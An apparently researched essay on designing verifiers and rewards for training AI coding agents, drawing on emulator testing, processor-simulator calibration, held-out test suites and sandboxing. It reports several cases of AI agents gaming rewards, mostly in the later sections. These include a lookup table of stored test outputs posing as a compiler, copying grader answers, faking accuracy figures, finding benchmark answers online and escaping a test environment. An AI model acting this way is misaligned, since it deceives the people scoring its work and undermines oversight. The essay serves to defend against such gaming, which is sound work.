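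Speedrunners have also produced a demanding check of emulators. They use an emulator to record which buttons to press in each frame of a game, and some then play the recording back on a real console. This works only if the console responds exactly as the emulator did. If the console takes one frame longer to load a level, every later button press comes at the wrong time, and the run soon fails. A half-hour recording is therefore a long test of the emulator, in which a small early error is likely to become obvious.

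Alyosha tried an old recording of a Dragon Ball game in GBAHawk and on the console. It failed at the same place and in the same way on both, after about 30 seconds. In BizHawk, another emulator, it failed later. Although useless as a speedrun, the recording was good evidence that GBAHawk behaves like the real machine, at least for those 30 seconds. A recording of another game, Snood, crashes the console, and he hadn't found out why.

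### Using these checks to train an agent

A real console is an excellent reference for an agent's emulator, because the designer can record its outputs before training begins, on hardware the agent can't reach or alter. The recordings are files, so the designer must keep the ones that determine the reward where the agent can't read them. Public suites such as SingleStepTests are poor choices for computing the reward, because a model may have seen them in its training data. The designer can instead record new tests from a real chip, as many as the budget allows.

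Comparing every cycle makes a test much harder to pass by accident or with a shortcut, but it's only fair when the task requires specific intermediate steps. A cycle-accurate emulator has to reproduce the order of events on the bus, whereas a C compiler can use any intermediate steps that produce a correct program. Even for an emulator, the verifier has to ignore anything the hardware doesn't determine, such as the value on a wire that no chip is driving.

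Games, demos and recorded button presses make good held-out tests because their creators used whatever the machine allowed, including combinations that a test writer wouldn't think of. They are most useful when the agent doesn't know which ones will be scored. SNES emulators worked best on the games that everyone checked, and an agent that knew the test games would have the same incentive as those emulators' developers to add fixes for individual games.

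The history of emulators probably makes these checks look more reliable than they would be in training. Alyosha and Near wanted their emulators to behave like the console, so they kept looking for faults after the tests had passed. OSNews quotes Near, after 15 years of work on bsnes, asking for help with the one remaining challenge, the exact timing of the video chips. An agent rewarded for passing tests has no reason to look further. Alyosha bought the hardware to check the faulty test of cartridge memory, but training on that test would have taught an agent to finish every write instantly, which would have made its emulator less accurate.

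A reward for accuracy alone would also give the agent no reason to make its emulator fast enough for playing games. Alyosha estimated that Mesen ran about four times as fast as GBAHawk with nearly comparable accuracy, so a designer could ask for both accuracy and speed by also setting a minimum speed on a fixed computer.

Real chips of the same model don't always give the same results. When volunteers ran the *8080/8085 CPU Exerciser* on 8080s from different manufacturers, AMD's chips differed from the others in two of the 25 groups of instructions. AMD had built one kind of instruction the way Intel originally intended. According to a change log at MAME Testers, Z80s from Zilog, NEC and Toshiba set the undocumented flags differently after the SCF and CCF instructions. Rak adds that any model of Z80 can give random results for these two instructions on some circuit boards, even if neither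 the chip nor the board is faulty.

A real machine can fail a test written to check whether emulators match real machines. In the forum thread *Testing emulators using z80test-1.0. Quck results*, one user ran the tests on an original ZX Spectrum, and it failed one for SCF. A reward that required every test to pass would have given that Spectrum a score of zero. To avoid this, the designer should tell the agent which model and revision to copy, run each test several times on several consoles of that kind, and drop any test whose results differ.

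## How research simulators of processors were measured against hardware

Processor designers also write programs that imitate hardware, but mostly to find out how fast the hardware would run. Manufacturing a chip to try out an idea is slow and expensive, so they add the idea to a simulator, run ordinary programs on it and count the clock cycles. If a program takes time $T_{\text{real}}$ on the hardware and the simulator predicts $T_{\text{sim}}$, the timing error is

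$$\frac{T_{\text{sim}} - T_{\text{real}}}{T_{\text{real}}}$$

An error of +20% means the predicted time is 20% too long. Researchers usually ignore the sign and average the size of the error over several programs. A simulator that works quite differently from the machine can still have a low average error, so the average is a risky reward for an agent building a simulator or a cycle-accurate emulator, even though it is an obvious choice.

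### Checking the FLASH simulators against the finished machine

Researchers at Stanford spent about six years using simulators to design FLASH, a computer whose many processors share memory. Once the machine was running, *FLASH vs. (Simulated) FLASH* (Gibson, Kunz and colleagues, 2000) compared the machine's running times on four programs with the simulators' predictions. In the first tests with four processors, one simulator predicted times that were 7% too short for one program, 39% too short for another and 53% too long for a third.

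Some of the errors came from bugs. In one simulator, a mishandled cache instruction could stop the processor for about a million cycles, until a timer interrupt made it try again. Nobody noticed for months because programs still finished and a million cycles was a small part of their running time.

Other errors came from delays that the researchers had underestimated. When the processor can't find a memory address in a small lookup table, it runs a routine of 14 instructions. Two of the simulators simulated this as taking 25 and 35 cycles, but the real chip took 65.

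Adding detail didn't reliably make simulators more accurate. In the most detailed processor simulator, programs still ran 20% to 30% too fast after tuning, and a much simpler simulator was at least as accurate. Gibson and colleagues concluded that it's hard to know which details matter without hardware to compare against. *Performance Debugging through Microarchitectural Sensitivity and Causality Analysis* (2024) reports a similar result for gem5, a widely used open-source simulator. Gem5's average error when imitating an Intel Skylake processor was 87%, against 15% for Gus, a simulator that ran about ten times as fast.

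### How two errors can cancel

Suppose a memory read takes 10 cycles on a real processor, a division takes 20, and nothing else takes any time. A simulator wrongly counts 8 cycles for a read and 30 for a division. Its developer tunes it on a program with 500 reads and 100 divisions, and its total is 7,000 cycles, the same as the processor's.

| Program | Reads | Divisions | Real cycles | Simulated cycles | Error | Error after correcting only the division |
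|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning program | 500 | 100 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 0% | −14% |
| Mostly reads | 900 | 10 | 9,200 | 7,500 | −18% | −20% |
| Mostly divisions | 100 | 400 | 9,000 | 12,800 | +42% | −2% |

The two errors cancel in any program with five reads per division, so only a tuning program with a different mix would reveal them. If $r$ and $d$ are the delays for a read and a division, the tuning program requires only that $500r + 100d = 7{,}000$, which many pairs of values satisfy. Adding the program with mostly divisions also requires that $100r + 400d = 9{,}000$, and only $r = 10$ and $d = 20$ satisfy both equations.

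The last column shows a bigger problem for training. Correcting the division makes the simulator more accurate on average over the three programs, but it raises the error on the tuning program from zero to 14%. An agent rewarded for its score on that program would learn to undo the correction.

Gibson and colleagues found a real case of this in Mipsy, their simple simulator. Mipsy carries out one instruction at a time, whereas the processor in FLASH can carry out up to four. To compensate, users ran Mipsy with a faster clock than the real 150 MHz. The table shows the predicted running time on a single processor, after tuning, as a multiple of the real running time.

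| Program | Mipsy at 150 MHz | Mipsy at 225 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| FFT | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| LU | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Radix-Sort | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Ocean | 1.0 | 0.8 |

At 150 MHz, Mipsy looks accurate on Radix-Sort and Ocean only because two errors cancel. The clock was too slow to make up for running one instruction at a time, which lengthened the predicted running time. Mipsy also charged a single cycle for multiplications and divisions that take the real chip many more, which shortened it. When Gibson and colleagues added those missing cycles to the 225 MHz prediction for Radix-Sort, it rose from 0.71 to 1.02 times the real running time. Anyone who had tuned the clock on Radix-Sort and Ocean alone would have chosen 150 MHz and been wrong by 40% to 50% on the other two programs.

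Errors can also cancel between programs. If a simulator runs one program at twice the real speed and another at half, the geometric mean of the two ratios of simulated to real speed is exactly 1. *Performance Verification of the AmpereOne CPU Core* (Al-Otoom, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at the chip company Ampere Computing avoid this. They invert every ratio below 1 before averaging, so these two programs give an average of 2. They also currently require 90% of tests to be within 10% of the right speed. Both measures are easy to copy in a reward, but neither can detect errors that cancel inside a single program, as in the tuning program above.

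### Small tuning programs and full applications

Simulator developers usually tune on microbenchmarks, small programs that each stress one part of the processor. In *Measuring Experimental Error in Microprocessor Simulation* (2001), Desikan, Burger and Keckler used 21 of them to match a simulator to a workstation with an Alpha 21264 processor. By working through the causes of error one by one, they reduced the average error from 74.7% to 2%. One cause was a circuit, missing from the manufacturer's documentation, that calculates the targets of some jumps early.

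Desikan and colleagues then ran ten full applications from SPEC2000, a standard collection for measuring processor speed, and the simulator's average error was 18%. Predicted times ranged from 38% too long to 43% too short. The simulator and the workstation nevertheless had the same average speed, 1.05 instructions per cycle, which they call a coincidence. A reward based only on that average would have given the simulator a perfect score despite its errors on individual applications.

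Most of the error seems to have come from simulating the memory outside the processor, for which the researchers had little documentation. Errors were much smaller for programs that mostly stayed within the processor's caches. The error for one of these, eon, was only 0.9%, but that is weak evidence of accuracy on new programs, because the researchers had used eon to find and fix a delay that was one cycle too long.

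The gap can be much larger. *Portable Targeted Sampling Framework Using LLVM* (2025) describes a gem5 model of a server processor, the Ampere Altra, with errors below 5% on many microbenchmarks and above 600% on real applications. In the code sample with the largest error, most memory instructions moved two values at once, and gem5 appeared to split these into more steps than the chip did.

A microbenchmark may also fail to measure what its designer intended. In *Benchmarking for Single Feature Attribution with Microarchitecture Cliffs*, Zhen, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined one meant to show how many memory reads a processor can handle at once. Raising that number from one to three changed the measured speed by less than 1%, so a simulator with the wrong number would still pass.

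Their alternative is to increase the pressure on one mechanism gradually and look at how the running time changes. For example, one test measures the size of the list where a processor keeps its instructions in progress. A slow memory read blocks the front of the list, and the tester adds more and more quick instructions behind it. The running time stays flat until the list is full and then rises, which reveals the list's size. In XiangShan, an open-source processor design, the list holds 160 entries, but the gem5 model of XiangShan had 320.

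| Simulator and what it was matched to | Error on small tuning programs | Error on applications |
|---|---|---|
| Desikan and colleagues: Alpha workstation | 2% | 18% |
| *Portable Targeted Sampling Framework Using LLVM*: Ampere Altra | Under 5% on many | Over 600% on some |
| Zhen and colleagues: XiangShan design | 1.4% | 4.2% (integer programs), 7.5% (decimal arithmetic) |

Zhen and colleagues compared gem5 with XiangShan's own design code, which specifies the hardware cycle by cycle. This made their job easier in one respect, because they could look up how each mechanism worked. Correcting gem5's settings, such as queue sizes, reduced the error on the integer programs from 19.3% to 13.5%, and correcting its mechanisms reduced it to 4.2%. Some corrections made gem5 less accurate on particular programs, because they removed one of two errors that had been cancelling each other out.

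Architects often defend inaccurate simulators by arguing that they only need to rank ideas correctly, but a simulator can misjudge an idea that depends on a mechanism it models wrongly. Gibson and colleagues found some support for the architects' argument, since most of their simulators predicted fairly well how much faster a program would run with more processors. Zhen and colleagues found a counterexample when they tested a technique for predicting which memory reads must wait for earlier writes. The technique sped up a video-encoding program by 48.9% in gem5 before calibration, by 0.87% after calibration, and by close to zero in the design itself.

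### When AI agents do the tuning

In *BOOMerang*, Hermida-Rivera, Toubes and colleagues (2026) gave this kind of work to AI agents, at first mostly using Claude Opus 4.6. The agents edited gem5's code to match BOOM, another open-source processor design. They could run 36 microbenchmarks as often as they liked, but the researchers kept 42 other programs hidden from them.

The error on the visible programs kept falling, but the error on the hidden ones soon stopped improving. The researchers had agents write 50 more tests aimed at exposing disagreements. The tests exposed some, but fixing them didn't reduce the error on the hidden programs. That error fell only after the researchers made 22 longer and more varied programs visible. As in the example with reads and divisions, a different mix of work was more useful than a larger number of similar tests.

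The researchers then restarted the final version from an unmodified gem5, using Claude Opus 5.5. In two days and for about $1,560 in model costs, the agents reduced the average error to 2.8% over all the programs and 3.6% on 130 hidden samples from SPEC applications. The 3.6% figure is better evidence because the researchers had chosen changes to the visible set while watching results on the original hidden programs, although the visible set did include samples from one SPEC application.

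These results don't show that agents could match a manufactured chip as closely. The agents could read BOOM's design code, and the researchers ran the design with an idealised memory, which removed the main difficulty Desikan and colleagues had faced. Hermida-Rivera and colleagues also cite a 2014 study in which Gutierrez and colleagues tried to match gem5 to a real ARM processor by changing both the simulator's settings and its code, but found only limited agreement in how the two worked internally.

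A second set of agents did the reverse and added features from gem5 to BOOM's hardware design. Sometimes a faithful version of a feature scored worse because it exposed an older mismatch between gem5 and BOOM. To keep agents from distorting the feature to hide the mismatch, the researchers let them mark a design to be kept despite its score. The agents did this in 11 of 195 rounds. This seems to have worked well, but in training, a model rewarded for the outcome could learn to mark bad designs to be kept. It would be safer for the verifier to identify which mechanism is wrong.

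### Finding where two runs first differ

Chip designers can run a hardware design and a reference model on the same instructions and compare them step by step, which they call co-simulation. Balsom did much the same when he ran MartyPC alongside a real 8088. At Ampere, both the design and the model write a log of events, such as an instruction finishing or a cache lookup failing, with the time of each. Engineers plot how far the two runs have drifted apart. In one test of 10,000 measured instructions, most of the drift arose in five short stretches. The first was around instruction 10,500 (counting the warm-up), so an engineer could start by reading the two logs there.

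Comparing every later event is less useful because one small difference can cause thousands of others. Ampere's engineers had this problem with the prefetcher, a circuit that predicts which data a program will need and fetches it early. If two pieces of data arrived in a different order, the prefetcher could make a different prediction, and everything after that would differ too, even if the prefetcher was correct in both the hardware design and the model. They solved this by recording the events that reached the prefetcher in the hardware design and feeding those same events to the model's prefetcher, so any remaining difference had to come from the prefetcher's own logic.

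This exposed several faults in the hardware design. The design calculated some table positions and subtractions incorrectly, and it lost requests when it read and wrote a buffer at the same time. Separate tests of the branch predictor, which guesses which way a program will jump, also found tables whose sizes nobody had updated to match the specification. Al-Otoom and colleagues warn that the model and the design can share a mistake, which comparing them would not reveal. A new use can expose faults that earlier checks missed. When Hermida-Rivera and colleagues added features, they exposed two old bugs in the standard version of BOOM.

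A verifier for an emulator can use the same methods. It can report the first cycle at which the agent's emulator differs from the recorded console, then load the console's state from a later point into the emulator and continue, so that one early mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the test. The recording must include enough of the console's internal state to restart from.

The verifier should also not rely on logs that the agent's program produces. Hermida-Rivera and colleagues compared how gem5 and BOOM attributed delays to causes, and the disagreement fell from 8.4% to 3.3%. They didn't treat this as proof of better alignment, because the agents could change how gem5 calculated those figures. With an emulator, the verifier can supply the memory itself and record each read and write as it happens, so the agent's program has to make the right accesses at the right times.

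## Holding tests back and knowing how much they prove

Held-out tests (ones the agent never sees) can reveal that an agent is improving only on the tests it can see, as happened when agents tuned gem5. But a wrong program can pass held-out tests too, so the designer needs to know how likely that is. Researchers in automated program repair, who write software that fixes bugs without a programmer, had the same problem before language models could write useful code.

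### Repairs that deleted the feature

The repair tool GenProg takes a faulty program and a test suite with at least one failing test. It makes random edits, such as deleting a line or copying one from elsewhere in the program, and keeps any patch that passes every test. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checked the patches and found that GenProg had correctly fixed two bugs.

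For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the patches gave the right output even on the test inputs. Some of the test scripts only checked that the program exited normally. Of the 110 patches that gave the right outputs, 104 were equivalent to deleting functionality, and some deletions removed safety checks and made the program easier to attack.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only delete functionality. Its patches passed the tests for 27 bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg, but correctly fixed only three of the 27. A task designer can easily run a similar check. If a tool that only deletes code often earns the reward, the tests are too weak to train on.

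They also corrected the test scripts, added a test that exposed each bad patch, and reran GenProg, which then produced no patches. The better tests prevented false positives, but the correct repairs were mostly beyond the edits GenProg could make.

Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), used two independent test suites to measure overfitting in program repair. They collected 998 faulty programs from an introductory programming course. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment descriptions. A tool called KLEE generated most of the other, which exercises every branch of the instructor's solutions. When GenProg, an automated repair tool, used the instructor's tests to find a patch, the median patch passed all of those tests but only 75% of the KLEE tests. Patches overfitted more when GenProg had fewer tests, and when it used the KLEE tests and the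 researchers held back the instructor's. The students' own fixes overfitted about as much as GenProg's, so overfitting can happen without any attempt to cheat.

In one assignment, the program had to return the median of three numbers. One of GenProg's patches returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. It passed all six KLEE tests because the second number was smaller than the first in only one of them (2, 0, 1), where the third number is the median. Given 8, 6 and 2, it returned 2 instead of 6. With a different random seed, GenProg produced a version that is right for every input. Its checks for equal numbers, which Smith and colleagues object to, are harmless because when two of the three numbers are equal, that value is the median. A reward based on the KLEE tests would have been the same for both versions.

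### Testing features together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses two test suites to evaluate AI agents on much larger projects. The reference solutions for its 30 tasks range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to 110,000 for an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests that each check one feature. An average of 93 held-out tests check combinations of those features. In the database task, for example, visible tests separately check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and a held-out test might use all three in one query. The specification requires the combinations to work, so a correct program passes both suites.

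Zhao and colleagues subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible one and call the result the reward hacking gap:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their held-out scores varied widely. The largest gap between visible and held-out scores was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks where it had more than 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$), and some of the test suites are small. One database task has 11 held-out tests, so a single failure changes its gap by nine points.

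Giving the agents more time to improve their programs didn't remove the gap. In each run, the agent revised its program repeatedly while a search procedure chose which version to build on. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the largest gaps often grew. In the same team's earlier study of code for graphics processors, the gap between success on the visible measure and success in realistic use grew from 26 points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

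The most extreme case came from the C compiler task. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compiled the visible test programs with GCC, ran them, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each source file in the table and produced a program that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected the table because it used only the visible score, and training on visible tests alone would push a model toward the same kind of solution.

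Zhao and colleagues also made some combination tests visible. This reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. Extra visible tests seem to help when an agent could already build the combinations but had no reason to.

### Cheating or inability

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap between visible and held-out test scores as reward hacking, which seems too broad. Codex's real compiler had a gap of 10 points, presumably because combinations of features are harder to get right than single features. The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent had built features that worked separately but not together. In one database, the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join, and the program passed 100% of the visible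 tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Stronger models also had smaller gaps, as we would expect if much of the gap comes from inability. As *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out, *SpecBench* measures a difference in test results. Other methods look directly for stored answers or altered tests.

A gap can also appear because some behavior was never tested during development. Zhao and colleagues ran their tests on the compiler that Carlini's agents had built at Anthropic, and it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the gap came from invalid programs it should have rejected, such as one that declares the same variable twice. According to Zhao and colleagues, its development had relied on a large suite that only checks whether valid programs run correctly.

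The cause of a failure doesn't matter for the reward, because a database that can't combine a join with a grouping shouldn't earn full reward, whatever the reason. But the designer needs to know the cause to decide what to change. Stored answers mean the verifier needs improving, while honest failures may mean the model needs easier tasks or more informative visible tests.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found held-out tests less useful in *EVILGENIE*. They gave agents 154 hard problems from programming contests, in a folder where the agents could read the expected answers and edit the test script. They held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests and failed at least one held-out test. The researchers reviewed these by hand and classified seven as reward hacking, three as heuristics that work only for some inputs, and four as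 honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more heuristics passed every test because the original suites were weak. An AI judge that read the code did better. On the problems with clear tests, GPT-5 as the judge wrongly flagged one submission and missed no known cheating, so the held-out tests added little.

Differences between the two studies probably explain this. Gabor and colleagues sampled their held-out tests at random from the same suite as the visible ones, so a heuristic that worked on one set would often work on the other. The held-out tests in *SpecBench* check something harder. Solutions to contest problems are also short enough for an AI judge to read in full, and Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers had much less success with AI judges on SWE-bench.

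The researchers also wanted to find every attempt to cheat, including hard-coded answers that failed even the visible tests. A reward only has to give these attempts no credit. On the clearly specified problems, no submission with hard-coded answers passed the held-out tests, so the tests worked well for that purpose. Nine other problems had faulty tests, most of which accepted only one of several valid answers. One required the pair (20250126, 1), although any positive whole number could have replaced 20250126. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine problems, compared with one of the other 145.

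### How many tests are enough

Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction $p$ of all inputs. If the verifier picks $n$ inputs independently and at random, the program passes every test with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

The table shows this probability for the smallest, average and largest held-out suites in *SpecBench*, and for two larger suites.

| Share of inputs the program gets wrong ($p$) | 11 tests | 93 tests | 299 tests | 1,000 tests | 3,000 tests |
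|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 0.006% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| 1% | 90% | 39% | 5% | 0.004% | Under 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 74% | 37% | 5% |

A program that fails on one input in a hundred has a 39% chance of passing 93 tests. For a program with failure rate $p$, the designer needs about $3/p$ tests to bring that chance below 5%, which is 300 tests for $p = 1\%$ and 3,000 for $p = 0.1\%$.

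The formula overstates a suite's strength if the tests resemble one another, since ten tests of nearly the same query may reveal no more than one. The value of $p$ depends on how the designer chooses the inputs. A compiler that wrongly accepts invalid programs may never fail on a valid one, in which case no number of valid test programs will expose the fault. Choosing inputs well can also greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If a fault affects 0.1% of ordinary inputs but 10% of inputs at the edge of the allowed range, 29 edge cases are about as likely to expose it as 3,000 ordinary inputs.

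Testing many attempts makes it more likely that a wrong one passes. If each of 64 attempts fails on a different 1% of inputs, 299 tests give any one attempt a 5% chance of passing, but there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 64 passes. Reducing that to 5% takes about 710 tests. Running that many is practical if a reference program supplies the answers. However, the calculation assumes that the attempts don't depend on the tests, which isn't true in training because the model is changed toward whatever earned reward.

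In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three models write GPU programs over many rounds, keeping a new version only if it scored better on a set of measured configurations. After the last round, he tested the final program on a configuration he had held back. He didn't ask the models to cheat, but of the 53 programs that beat the original on the measured configurations, 16 did not beat it on the held-back one. One program had a fast route that applied only when one parameter equalled 2, as it did in every measured configuration. The program ran 8.1 times as fast as the original when the parameter was 2, but slower than the original when it was 3.

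Gallego attributes 11 of the 16 failures to programs that favoured the measured configurations, sometimes giving wrong results on others. In three more, the program used a strategy that happened to suit the measured data. The other two were real improvements that the held-back configuration couldn't reveal, because the original program already ran at the hardware's limit there. As in *EVILGENIE*, a poor held-back result doesn't by itself prove cheating.

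The descriptions of three tasks accidentally revealed the held-back configuration. Some models wrote special-case code for it and passed, but this code disappeared when Gallego removed the information. He advises holding back something with too many possible values to list, such as the statistical distribution of the data. The agent should know everything the program must do, but not which cases the verifier will test.

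### How a hidden suite leaks

An agent can learn about hidden tests from its scores alone. Suppose a hidden suite has 93 yes-or-no questions, and the reward is the share the program answers correctly. An agent could find all 93 answers in 94 submissions, without understanding any question, by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rises. In training, the model may never see its score, but each update makes answers from high-scoring rollouts more likely, which has a similar effect more slowly. A reward given only for passing every test reveals much less, but an agent that rarely succeeds also learns less from it.

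In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how large the effect can be. They generated 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 to hold back, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no method could be right about new examples more than 50% of the time. Following a common procedure, they kept the attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. The resulting predictor was right on more than 63% of the held-out examples. Because they had used those examples to choose the attributes, the score no longer measured how well the predictor would do on new ones.

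Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what it reveals about the held-out set. When an analyst asks how well a predictor does, the algorithm compares the predictor's training and held-out scores. It returns the training score unless the two differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold. In that case, it returns the held-out score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In theory, the number of questions that a held-out set of $n$ examples can support grows exponentially with $n$, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than $n^2$.

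The method doesn't suit this job very well, though a verifier could use it by treating the visible tests as the training set. A model that is learning to exploit the visible tests will overfit repeatedly, so it could use up the budget quickly. The guarantee also assumes that the held-out cases are a random sample of the cases that matter, whereas the held-out tests in *SpecBench* are deliberately harder than the visible ones. If there is a reference program, generating new tests is simpler. If new answers are hard to get, as with recordings from a console, the designer can rotate several suites and keep one that never affects a reward. The designer also shouldn't use that suite to choose which version of the model to keep, since this would leak information too.

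### Measuring a suite before using it

Coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run, is easy to measure but doesn't show whether the tests would notice a mistake. Mutation testing measures this more directly. The designer makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. These copies are called mutants, and the mutation score is

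$$\frac{\text{mutants that fail at least one test}}{\text{all mutants whose behaviour differs from the original's}}$$

For example, we can make seven mutants of a correct program for the median assignment, which returns the median of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Each mutant returns the largest number instead in one situation. The table shows which mutants Smith and colleagues' two suites would detect.

| The mutant returns the largest number when | KLEE suite (6 tests) | Instructor's suite (7 tests) |
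|---|---|---|
| $a < b < c$ | Detected | Detected |
| $a < c < b$ | Detected | Detected |
| $b < a < c$ | Missed | Detected |
| $b < c < a$ | Detected | Detected |
| $c < a < b$ | Missed | Detected |
| $c < b < a$ | Missed | Detected |
| exactly two numbers are equal | Detected | Missed |
| **Mutation score** | **4/7 = 57%** | **6/7 = 86%** |

The KLEE suite ran every branch of the instructor's solution, yet it misses three of the seven faults. GenProg's bad patch was wrong in two of the situations the KLEE suite misses, $b < a < c$ and $c < b < a$. The instructor's suite is better, but none of its tests uses exactly two equal numbers. If the KLEE test for 0, 0 and 1 were added, it would score 100%.

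Mutation scores are also useful for training models to write tests. *Ockhamareto* (2026) bases 80% of its reward on them and none on coverage, because a model can raise coverage by running a function and checking only that it returned something. In an example from *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), a model has fixed a bug, and an adversary writes eight subtly wrong versions of the fix. A test that checks only whether the reported input still causes an error detects at most one of them. A version counts as detected only if it fails an explicit check, so a test can't earn credit by crashing.

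There is less evidence that higher mutation scores make tests much better at picking out correct programs. *MIST-RL* (2026) trained a model on mutation scores, and the model's test suites were 19% shorter than those of an earlier test-writing model and detected more faults. When the researchers used the suites to choose among candidate programs, they picked a correct one on 62.8% of the benchmark's 164 problems, only two problems more than with the earlier model's suites (61.6%).

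Mutants can reveal a missing category of tests, though. If the designer removes a reference compiler's check for duplicate variables, the compiler still compiles every valid program correctly. A suite of only valid programs can't detect this mutant, so the designer knows to add invalid ones. Mutants are less useful for predicting how an agent will cheat, because a cheat such as a table of stored answers isn't a small change to a correct program.

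The designer can estimate where tests will reward wrong answers by examining what a model submits before training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes an audit that did this with 16 solutions to each task. The researchers then trained two copies of the model, one on the original tests and one on a stricter set. The false-positive share of the original tests was 44 points higher on the tasks the audit had flagged than on the rest. The original tests gave 8.4 points more reward than the stricter set, with no measured change in ability on held-out tasks. About half of the suspect rewards had gone to wrong code, and the other half came from quirks of the test suites, so the designer should inspect disagreements between the suites before deciding that the stricter one is right.

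### Refreshing the tests

Generated inputs let the designer replace tests faster than the model can adapt to them, but they don't guarantee better programs. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) added generated tests to the suites for 224 bugs. The repair tools often produced different patches, but the extra tests weren't effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones. Smith and colleagues' results suggest that generated tests can fall short by leaving out some kinds of input. KLEE chose inputs to reach branches in the code, so half of its tests for the median function had repeated numbers, and three of the six possible orders of different numbers never appeared.

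A test generator should start from the specification. A database with 40 features has 780 possible pairs of features and 9,880 groups of three. The designer can write a program that builds a random query from any chosen group, runs it on the reference database, and records the answer. A few thousand queries can then test every pair several times and sample the larger groups, with new table contents for each round of training. When a wrong program earns a reward, the designer should change the generator to produce the kind of input that would have exposed the error, because a single fixed test only gives the model one more case to fit. The designer can also keep a few dozen pairs out of training and test them only occasionally. If the model passes the pairs it has trained on but fails these, it has probably learned to handle particular combinations without building a database in which any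 features can work together.

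## Closing off the verifier and attacking it before training

Hidden tests protect a reward only if the agent can't read them, replace them or change the score they produce. An agent that works on a project for days can run commands and write files throughout, so it has many chances to find a weakness. The designer has to keep everything that determines the score out of the agent's reach, and should try hard to break that separation before training starts.

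### Earning the reward without doing the work

The easiest way for an agent to cheat is to copy an answer it can already reach. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a coding model called IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4% on SWE-bench but got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the accepted fix from the repository's history. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly would have taken about eight commands, but o3 found a file of the grader's data in the task folder and copied the answers in two. When Thaman removed that file, o3 solved the task honestly.

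The defence is to delete the history after the task's starting point, keep the answers on another machine and cut off the internet. Deleting later history has almost no drawbacks, but cutting off the internet makes honest work harder because developers constantly download packages and look things up. The designer therefore has to supply copies of whatever an honest solution needs. It's still worth doing because, as Rogero notes, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was being tested on, then found the answers online and decoded them. The block also has to hold against an agent that attacks it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions a July 2026 case in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers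 to a security evaluation.

Agents can also edit the tests. The usual defence is to restore a clean copy before scoring, but this fails if the agent's code can still affect the tests while they run. SWE-bench restores known test files but leaves any new files the agent has added. Wang and colleagues showed that adding one nine-line file could make almost every task count as passed.

A stronger defence is to run the submission on one machine and judge its outputs on another, so the submission never shares a process with the code that scores it. This is easy for an emulator or a command-line tool, which takes an input and produces an output. It's harder for a library, because ordinary tests call the library's functions directly. The designer has to write a small program that passes inputs to the library and sends back the results, and treat those results as untrusted data.

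Removing the original program from the scoring machine, as MirrorCode does, stops a submission from calling it, but some tasks let the agent use part of the original. In one compiler task, for example, the agent may use GCC to assemble and link its output but not to compile C. The verifier also needs the original's answers. If it runs the original alongside the submission, it has to check that the submission isn't forwarding requests to the original. Recording the answers in advance avoids that problem but requires recording new ones whenever the tests change.

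Finally, an agent can interfere with the score itself. In another of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to train a small machine-learning model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, found that it never loaded the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. The verifier should recompute any result it rewards, using data the agent hasn't seen. This adds computing time, but testing a trained model takes much less of it than training one.

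The verifier should also give no reward when scoring crashes or runs out of time, or agents will learn to crash it. This rule can punish honest work when a machine fault causes the failure. In one set of 746 failed runs on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long software tasks, 141 failed before the agent took a step. A designer should discard runs like these instead of scoring them as zero.

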